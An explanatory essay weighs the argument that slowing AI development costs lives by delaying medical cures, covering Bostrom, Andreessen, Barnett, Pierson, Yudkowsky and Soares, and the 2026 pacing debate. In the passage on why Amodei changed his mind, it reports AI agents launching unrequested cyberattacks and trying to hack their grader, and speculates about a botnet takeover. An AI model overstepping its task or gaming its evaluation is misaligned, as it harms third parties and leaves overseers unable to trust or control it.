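# Promised medical breakthroughs as an argument against slowing AI development

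## The argument and what it assumes

Many people who build, fund or write about artificial intelligence expect it to transform medicine. Some of them therefore oppose slowing AI down, arguing that this would postpone cures and that people would die waiting. Accelerationists, who hold this view most firmly, want developers to move as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now.

People who want a slowdown mostly fear a catastrophe in which AI kills most or all people or permanently takes control from them. Many of them also expect AI to deliver the promised cures. For example, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and also called for a slower pace. Expecting medical breakthroughs therefore does not by itself determine whether someone supports a slowdown, so the argument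 needs other assumptions.

### Five premises

The short version of the argument is that AI will cure the diseases that kill people, so more people die with every day of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day if humanity forgoes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This short version combines five claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

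1. Advanced AI will yield major cures. The evidence here is what AI has delivered in medicine so far, and how much support the larger promises have.

2. Slowing AI postpones those cures. A month's delay in AI delays a cure by a month only if everything else is waiting for the AI. This premise therefore depends on how much of the wait for a cure AI can shorten, on whether reform of trials and approvals would do more, and on whether systems built for a single scientific task could find the cures while general ones wait. It could also fail in a different way, if accidents and public backlash after a rush held the cures up for longer than a slowdown would.

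3. People die during the wait who would otherwise have lived. How many depends on which diseases the delayed cures would have treated, and on who would have received them.

4. Those deaths count against slowing. Hardly anyone would give them no weight. People disagree over whether blocking a cure is like killing or more like failing to rescue, and over who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

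5. Nothing on the other side outweighs them. The main candidate is the risk of catastrophe, so the test is a comparison: the lives lost to delay against the lives that a slower and perhaps safer path would protect.

The first three premises are enough to show that a slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Showing that nobody should slow down requires all five, and writers on both sides sometimes move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one without justifying the step. The factual premises can also be partly true. If AI could prevent half as many deaths as its promoters expect, a delay would still lead to preventable deaths, but half as many.

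### What a slowdown can mean

Broadly, a slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which the most capable AI systems (frontier AI) improve. A pause is a stricter form, in which developers stop training or releasing more capable systems for a set or open-ended period. These measures vary so much in length and scope that an estimate of lives lost means little unless it is tied to a specific one.

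The mildest form of slowdown is a company holding back its own model. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes one version as "burning a lead", in which a company ahead of its rivals uses its lead time for safety work. Carlsmith points out that this gives the company only as much time as its lead. The length of the lead also limits the harm to patients. If a rival soon offers something comparable, patients lose little, and the company can meanwhile use the unreleased model for biology research.

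A company can also delay using a new model to build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day delay for each new model throughout the period of rapid progress would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Starting one big training run six weeks late, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates have wide uncertainty and don't cover medicine. If cures arrive a fixed time after capable AI, they would be delayed by the same few weeks, or by less if clinical trials set the pace.

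A licensing law could go further by barring a developer from releasing a model, or perhaps even training it, until an official body accepted the evidence that it was safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed similar powers, together with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delay from the power to block a model is harder to estimate. A developer might lose weeks if its evidence is good, or years if its models keep failing their tests, so any count of the lives at stake depends on a guess about how hard safety will be to achieve.

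A cap on training limits how much computation may go into a new model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of extinction. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip), requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when they wrote, exceeded it roughly fourfold. People could still use existing systems, and developers could still train small ones. How much a cap delays cures therefore depends on whether finding them requires a large general system or only specialised scientific AI, such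 as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith thinks the range of harmless systems may be wide and that they could in principle bring many of the same benefits, but he expects the trade-offs to be more painful than their advocates hope.

Scher and colleagues make the cap part of a global ban that would also restrict research into better algorithms. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban, which could postpone superintelligence for decades. They list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among its drawbacks, and the medical argument is strongest against a delay this long. It also matters whether the ban ever ends, because a cure that never comes is lost to everyone who would have needed it, not just to the people who die during a ten-year delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a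 global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it.

### How many people die, and how a drug reaches them

The death toll in these arguments comes from the United Nations. *World death and birth rate* (Statistics Times, 2025) reports the UN's 2024 projections as 62.39 million deaths worldwide in 2024 and 63.14 million in 2025, or 172,975 a day. The familiar "170,000 a day" and "62 million a year" are rounded versions of the same estimate. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives a world population of about 8.2 billion for 2025, so roughly one person in 130 dies each year. The UN expects annual deaths to rise to 122.9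 million in 2100 as populations age.

Most of these people die of chronic disease. Standard of Care's *Deaths* attributes about 19.8 million deaths a year, or 32% of the total, to cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, and nearly 10 million to cancer. Respiratory disease and dementia are the next large groups. Noncommunicable diseases as a whole account for about three-quarters of deaths, excluding pandemic deaths. Global Issues' *'The world is failing its health checkup,' says WHO* (2025) reports that the World Health Organization found them to be the leading causes of death among people under 70 as well.

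The 62 million figure is best read as an upper limit on the deaths that could result from a year's delay. It includes deaths from road crashes, murder and illnesses that existing drugs treat, although Bostrom expects superintelligence to prevent some of those too. Medicine also advances without frontier AI. According to IPS News, a 65-year-old could expect to live another 11 years in 1950 and can expect another 18 today. A slowdown would forfeit only the medical progress that the most capable AI would add.

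Progress of either sort has to go through the same long process before it helps anyone. Researchers usually start with a target, often a protein that drives the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They repeatedly alter the molecule to make it more potent and less toxic, then test it in cells and animals. If the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) allows it, they begin clinical trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for first signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in many patients, often thousands, usually against a placebo or the standard treatment. The regulator then reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug. Then someone still has to manufacture it, pay for it and prescribe it. The process commonly takes ten years or more, and most candidates fail along the way.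 Computation can greatly speed up the search for a molecule, but it does less for a trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether they live longer. Such a trial is a bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

### From *Astronomical Waste* to the autumn of 2026

The argument began outside medicine, with Bostrom's (2003) *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by developing any advanced technology late. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than 10¹³ potential lives.

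Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety before speed, even though the argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices can change when we settle them by decades at most, whereas extinction would lose everything. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years. This became a common argument for putting safety first, though it has critics. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that the usual case for delay rests on ethical assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. It grants that a consistent utilitarian version is possible, for instance if the AIs that people create turn out not to be conscious in a way that matters morally.

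The medical argument comes from a later passage of the 2003 paper, on what Bostrom called the person-affecting view. This view counts the interests of people who exist and not those of people who might be born later. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. But the people alive now, and not just humanity, must survive to enjoy the new technology, and they are ageing. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view has a reason to value speed and must balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper quantifies that balance.

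For two decades, mostly philosophers discussed the question. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The Guardian (2023) reported that no pause followed. A six-month pause would have been short compared with the decade or more that it takes to develop a new drug.

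Later demands went further. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues took this statement as their starting point.

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed pacing, while other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Within weeks, *Time* published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). At the end of November Amodei argued for slowing down but rejected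 an outright pause, partly because of AI's "great benefits". Lifland replied the next day that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

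## The case that slowing AI costs lives

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) bluntly makes the medical argument against slowing AI. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

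Andreessen believes technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also believes more technology can solve any material problem, and cites the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation and vaccines as the solution to pandemics. He regards AI as "a universal problem solver", so he expects it to solve many problems at once. He considers medicine to be "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

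Andreessen is extrapolating from earlier technologies. He names no disease that AI has cured or is close to curing, and his examples of deaths that AI could prevent are those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Preventing crashes and friendly fire doesn't require new drugs. A safer car doesn't have to pass a phase 3 trial, so AI might cut road deaths sooner than cancer deaths. But a company can train an AI system just to drive, and many kinds of slowdown would still allow that.

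Andreessen also responds to the suspicion that investors make this argument for profit. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it produces, and the rest of society gets the other 98%. If AI follows the same pattern, the public would lose about 50 times as much from a slowdown as AI companies would. But this ratio only describes how gains are shared, and doesn't include what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

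Andreessen's claim covers "any" deceleration, which taken literally includes a company holding a model back for two weeks of testing, even if no patient gets a drug later as a result. To call the deaths murder, he must also assume that blocking a cure is morally like killing, which many people dispute. He doesn't weigh any opposing considerations in either sentence. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he writes that he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and he lists "leaps into the unknown" among the things he values.

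Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to the manifesto's author and was due to host him at a forum on AI eight days after the manifesto appeared.

### What a six-month pause would have delayed

A more cautious version of the argument had appeared that spring, in the week after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, from three different Washington think tanks, opposed the six-month pause the letter proposed. They had just served on an AI commission assembled by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. The commission's report listed faster and cheaper life-science research among the benefits of AI, so the medical argument was already part of a business group's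 case to policymakers.

Their medical evidence came from the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group. The commission learned there about AI for the early detection of strokes, heart attacks and cancers, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The three wrote that pausing AI "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances". They expected a pause to sacrifice benefits outside medicine too, such as cheaper energy from better-run nuclear reactors.

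The pause would probably not have affected most of the clinic's work. The letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, though Orrell, Thierer and Meserole described it as a call to freeze AI research and deployment for six months. A hospital could have kept using and improving a program that reads scans. But if finding the treatments for Alzheimer's requires a general system more capable than GPT-4, six months without one could eventually affect patients.

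The same three writers also observed that many of these breakthroughs would take years to develop, deploy and adopt. They meant this as reassurance, because it would give courts, consumer protection law and product recalls time to deal with problems as they arose. But it also weakens their medical argument, since a six-month pause in training new models may add little to a wait of years.

### A billion early deaths

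In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Matthew Barnett argues that a pause that set major medical discoveries back by ten years could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. That is more than the roughly 630 million people who would die of all causes in ten years at the current rate estimated by the UN.

The number makes most sense for treatments that stop ageing or greatly extend healthy life, which Barnett has in mind along with cures for particular diseases. Curing a single disease would do much less, because an 85-year-old who survives cancer may well die of heart disease or dementia a few years later, whereas a treatment that stopped ageing would protect against all three. The number is also for a ten-year setback to medicine, which a ten-year pause in AI would not necessarily cause.

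Barnett complains that people who want a pause rarely address the deaths it would cause. He says they treat human extinction as so bad that any delay is worth it if it makes extinction slightly less likely, whatever happens to people in the meantime. This reasoning goes back to calculations like the one in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. If a calculation includes 10²³ or more potential people, the eight billion alive today barely affect the total. Barnett thinks any moral theory with this implication is mistaken, and says he would reject it even if he thought AI were more dangerous.

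He starts from a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy the preferences of everyone who has them, which he applies to AIs as well as humans. On this view, a future civilisation run by AIs could be as valuable as one run by people. He therefore gives the survival of the human species no weight beyond the interests of its individual members. Many readers will disagree, but they can still accept his narrower point that anyone defending a pause that might lead to a very large number of deaths needs to mention those deaths.

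Barnett reminds his readers that these billions include their own parents and families. He also argues that if he had cancer and someone stopped the cure from arriving in time, he would consider that a harm, whatever others called it. But people alive today don't all have the same interest in speed. The case for it is strongest for those who are already old or seriously ill, because they are the least likely to live through a delay. A healthy 30-year-old could wait ten years for a treatment for ageing and still benefit from it, and other medical advances might help them in the meantime. They also have more years to lose if AI goes badly wrong.

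### Three arguments with the same conclusion

Opponents of a slowdown often move between three different arguments, and a simple comparison separates them. Let *L* be the number of people who die because a slowdown delays cures. Let *N* be the number of people whom a catastrophe would kill, and *r* the amount by which the slowdown lowers the probability of that catastrophe. If only people alive now count, and every life counts equally, the slowdown saves more lives than it costs when

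*r* × *N* > *L*.

A person can accept that AI is dangerous and that waiting would reduce the danger, but still oppose a slowdown by arguing that the benefit of earlier cures is greater. Barnett's billion deaths are an estimate of *L* in this argument, and Bostrom's 2026 paper works through the comparison in much more detail. The argument requires large medical gains, a long delay to them and wide access, because *L* shrinks if any of these falls short. It also requires giving little weight to people who might be born later, because counting them makes *N* enormous.

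Another argument is that the risks are small, so only the benefits count. A slowdown cannot remove more risk than there is. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, *r* is at most one in a million, and even a modest medical gain, such as a better cancer drug a year sooner, would be reason enough to go ahead. The argument can therefore hold even if AI's results in medicine are disappointing, but not if there is good evidence of danger. Barnett admits that his support for faster development depends in large part on the risk being low, although he rejects the appeal to vast numbers of future people for separate reasons.

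Andreessen's position is close to this. In June 2023, he argued that companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they wish (Fortune, 2023). He had attacked what he saw as a moral panic about AI, but he accepted one of the risks he discussed, that AI makes it easier for people to do harm. That concession is awkward for someone who expects AI to transform medicine, because a system that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases could presumably also help someone design a pathogen, unless its developers found a reliable way to stop it.

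Rejecting the most extreme forecasts doesn't establish that the risk is small. Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person), calls this thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). But someone can reject that thesis and still put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, which is far too high for the argument against slowing AI to work.

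The remaining argument is that a slowdown would fail or never end, so the deaths it caused would achieve nothing. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole warned in their R Street Institute essay that a halt by one side could erode the advantages of democracies over China. They noted that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. This worry gained support in September 2026, when China called the American executives' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The accusation makes an agreement look harder to reach, though governments often attack proposals in public before negotiating over them.

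If the slowdown fails in this way, however, most of the patients are still saved. Suppose that American companies stop and Chinese companies carry on. The Chinese systems then find the cures, perhaps somewhat later, and patients elsewhere are harmed only by the extra delay, provided they can get the drugs. To argue that a slowdown would cause many deaths without improving safety, its opponents must show that it would delay medicine but not reduce the danger. This could happen if a government restricted its own hospitals, drug companies and more careful AI developers while reckless developers abroad kept going. It depends on how the measure is designed, and a treaty that both countries enforced would not have this flaw.

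One worry is that a slowdown would be so effective that it became permanent. Barnett expects a pause to require large-scale surveillance and coercion because AI is becoming part of the whole economy, and he thinks the controls would be more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the extra time would do much good, since developers might use it to entrench existing prejudices and institutions. He concedes that a short pause of known length might help somewhat if someone could guarantee good use of the time without other downsides, but he doesn't expect a real pause to meet those conditions.

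If AI would have cured ageing, a permanent ban would raise *L* until it included nearly everyone alive today, while the reduction in risk could never exceed the initial risk. For people who count only the interests of the living, this is a powerful objection to a permanent ban. It is a weak objection to a 60-day wait, unless there is some reason to expect the wait to stretch into decades. Nor can anyone consistently object that the same slowdown would both collapse within a year and become permanent.

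Some advocates of a pause accept part of this reasoning. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably cannot do it alone. He still wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Patients would then wait longer for new treatments because of the pause and the slower pace afterwards, but they would not face an indefinite ban that only one side observed.

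In a sentence that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that his company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. For Amodei, then, the benefits are a reason to continue only while he thinks the risk is manageable. His view differs greatly from Andreessen's, although both expect AI to save a great many lives.

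### Bills, elections and business interests

The argument took on practical importance in September 2026, when Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development. According to Goertzel, Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the Trump White House pushed back. About two weeks later, Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of Cognizant, which sells technology services to other businesses, argued against pacing in *Time*. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reported that he told investors in October that AI and related work represented "a multibillion-dollar opportunity", and that the company had more than 8,500 AI engagements.

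Kumar and Andreessen both have money at stake in the spread of AI, but so do Amodei and Altman, who asked for a slower pace. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's premises, but it doesn't show that the premises are false. It also doesn't distinguish the two camps, since most of the prominent people in both make their living from AI.

Of that autumn's proposals, the medical argument applies most directly to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Opponents of the bill don't have to predict that governments would extend the ban, as opponents of a temporary pause do, because it would be permanent from the start.

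They would still have to show that the cures depend on superintelligence, because the ban would lead only to the deaths that superintelligence could prevent and permitted AI could not. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing would count almost all deaths, while someone who expects steady improvements to existing methods to deliver most of the gains might count only a small fraction of the deaths in Barnett's estimate.

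The industry's campaign money has gone into a different fight, over state regulation of AI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm were spending heavily on the 2026 midterm elections to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Super PACs are American political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, described tens of millions of dollars going toward both supporting and opposing AI.

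The medical argument is stronger against some state rules than others. Requiring a company to publish its safety plans would take some staff time but probably not delay any drug, while stopping it from training its next model might. Andreessen's objection to "any deceleration" applies to both laws if they slow AI at all, but the number of lives at stake could be close to zero for the first and very large for the second.

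## The case for slowing AI even if cures come later

People who want to slow AI down can accept that some patients would die waiting. They argue that society can correct the mistake of being too cautious, but not the mistake of moving so fast that AI kills everyone. Suppose a slowdown moves a cure for some cancer from 2034 to 2036. For the people who die of that cancer in those two years, the loss is permanent, but people who fall ill later can still have the treatment, and a government that has been too cautious can lift its restrictions. If AI kills everyone in 2034, nobody is left to treat or to change the policy.

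But that is no comfort to someone who dies in 2035. And although extinction is permanent, a slowdown might not prevent it. If a slowdown doesn't change the danger, *r* is zero in the comparison *r* × *N* > *L*, and the slowdown only loses lives. The case therefore also depends on the claims that the waiting patients would themselves die in the catastrophe and that people can use the extra time to make one less likely.

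### Patients face the danger too

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, Emma Pierson writes that she would rather live with her risk of cancer than see AI develop at its present speed. Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had learned 15 years earlier, at 20, that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met a researcher from a lab that developed early screens for cancer, who shared her dream of using AI to detect the disease. He later advised her on how to enter the field and helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate.

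According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson expects AI to help cancer research but doubts that it will cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the risks of rushing. Cancer researchers depend on clinical trials, have limited biological data and face ethical limits on experiments. Developers who train AI to play chess or write code have none of these constraints.

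These reasons mostly make *L* smaller. If a cure is far off whatever AI companies do, few patients would die because of a slowdown, but a reader who shares Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases within ten years won't accept the premise. Pierson's willingness to make a personal sacrifice is a separate point, and a more awkward one for accelerationists, who usually speak on patients' behalf. But she has a high risk of cancer, not a terminal diagnosis, and someone with months to live might choose differently.

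Yudkowsky and Soares make the point about patients more harshly in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies their book. They agree that superintelligence could cure cancer, heart disease and ageing far sooner than people could alone. Delaying it would therefore lead to more deaths, they say, if it weren't for the fact that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". Yudkowsky was an accelerationist for several years, but changed his mind when he concluded that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) would not come automatically with intelligence. Both men would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it properly, and they call "now or never" a false choice.

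They also suggest that the sick could rely instead on biomedical researchers, who can go on developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from narrowly focused AI. For people who would die before the cures arrive, the two recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. They argue that an AI system able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain.

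The first two suggestions don't replace what a delay would take away, because that research would also continue without a delay. Brain preservation would make up for the loss if it worked, but nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and nobody knows whether current methods preserve enough of its structure. Hardly any of the 62 million people who die each year have arranged for it.

The reply about killing the same people also depends heavily on the odds. If superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone, waiting is better for almost any patient. At 5%, the same patients would survive 19 times out of 20, perhaps with a cure, so the risk would have to be weighed against the chance of being cured. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less concede this. They treat doubt that a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone as a different disagreement, and reserve the word "madness" for people who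 think it likely and want to gamble anyway. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families in that danger.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international pause, uses lower odds. Its *FAQ* cites AI researchers' estimates of the chance that superintelligence leads to a very bad outcome, such as human extinction. The mean estimate was about 14%, though half of the researchers put it at 5% or less. The group asks whether you would board a new aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. A healthy passenger surely wouldn't, but the medical argument is about people who are dying, and a dying passenger might board if the plane were flying to the only hospital with a treatment.

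PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that pausing before the risks are large enough could forfeit benefits, and that people have to weigh those benefits against the risks. PauseAI thinks the risks are already large enough. It also borrows a rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when a deadline is uncertain, people should do what would be best if it were the earliest possible one. That rule works well when acting early sacrifices little, but the dispute here is over how much medical progress an early pause would sacrifice.

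### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei made the case for slowing down in September 2026, so critics can no longer dismiss it as the view only of people who expect little from AI or have no part in building it. He began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

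In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. This was a real change from January, when he warned that AI was an existential risk but considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*).

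Amodei explains the change by saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that this process, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might take over the entire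 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control their agents, and Amodei says that milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence of a risk of human extinction. Someone who already thought that risk was tiny could accept everything in his account and conclude that the industry needs better computer security. Amodei's argument relies on the faults persisting as the systems become more powerful.

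He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they need their governments' help.

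3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei tries to avoid choosing between speed and safety. He calls it reckless to build AI too fast, but doesn't want to give up its benefits. Pacing, as he defines it, doesn't halt training, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". This would delay cures less than a halt would. But he hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and if the most important cures need models that capable, some patients will also wait an extra year or two.

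### Support and opposition

The other heads of frontier companies answered within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He also told employees that the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

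Days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier company asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of the company's co-founders among the signatories.

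President Trump rejected the idea. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that he first said it would give China a competitive advantage, then called the premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after the essay appeared. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech also noted that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed any further. Trump's objections, like the Chinese government's, were mostly about rivalry between the two countries and had little to do with patients.

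The American government's position had shifted somewhat by the end of November. Amodei wrote then that a White House accord on superintelligence had called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Goertzel expected the slowdown to fail, and called it "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his reply. Puel notes that no AI company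 had made a unilateral commitment of this kind before, but considers the measures modest.

Venkatesh Rao (2026) also supports slowing AI, on accelerationist grounds, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. His slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that is right, pacing might bring cures sooner, and the trade-off between faster cures and safety would largely disappear.

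### What people would do with the time

Amodei considers this the central question about any slowdown, and thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 had no good answer. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to go wrong in interesting ways, so researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and what happens when they don't. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use the technology.

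The same plan includes outside evaluators. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An outside evaluator can check whether a company is using the time gained by slowing down for safety.

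In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. If the risk were fixed, a delay would only postpone the same danger, and the patients who died waiting for cures would have died for nothing. A slowdown saves lives only if people can reduce the risk. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but makes little attempt to argue for it.

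Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, doubts that a year or two would be enough even if AI speeds up safety research. If he is right, Amodei's shorter slowdown may not be worth the delay for patients, because most of the danger would remain. A slowdown of many years might remove most of the danger, but far more people would die waiting for cures.

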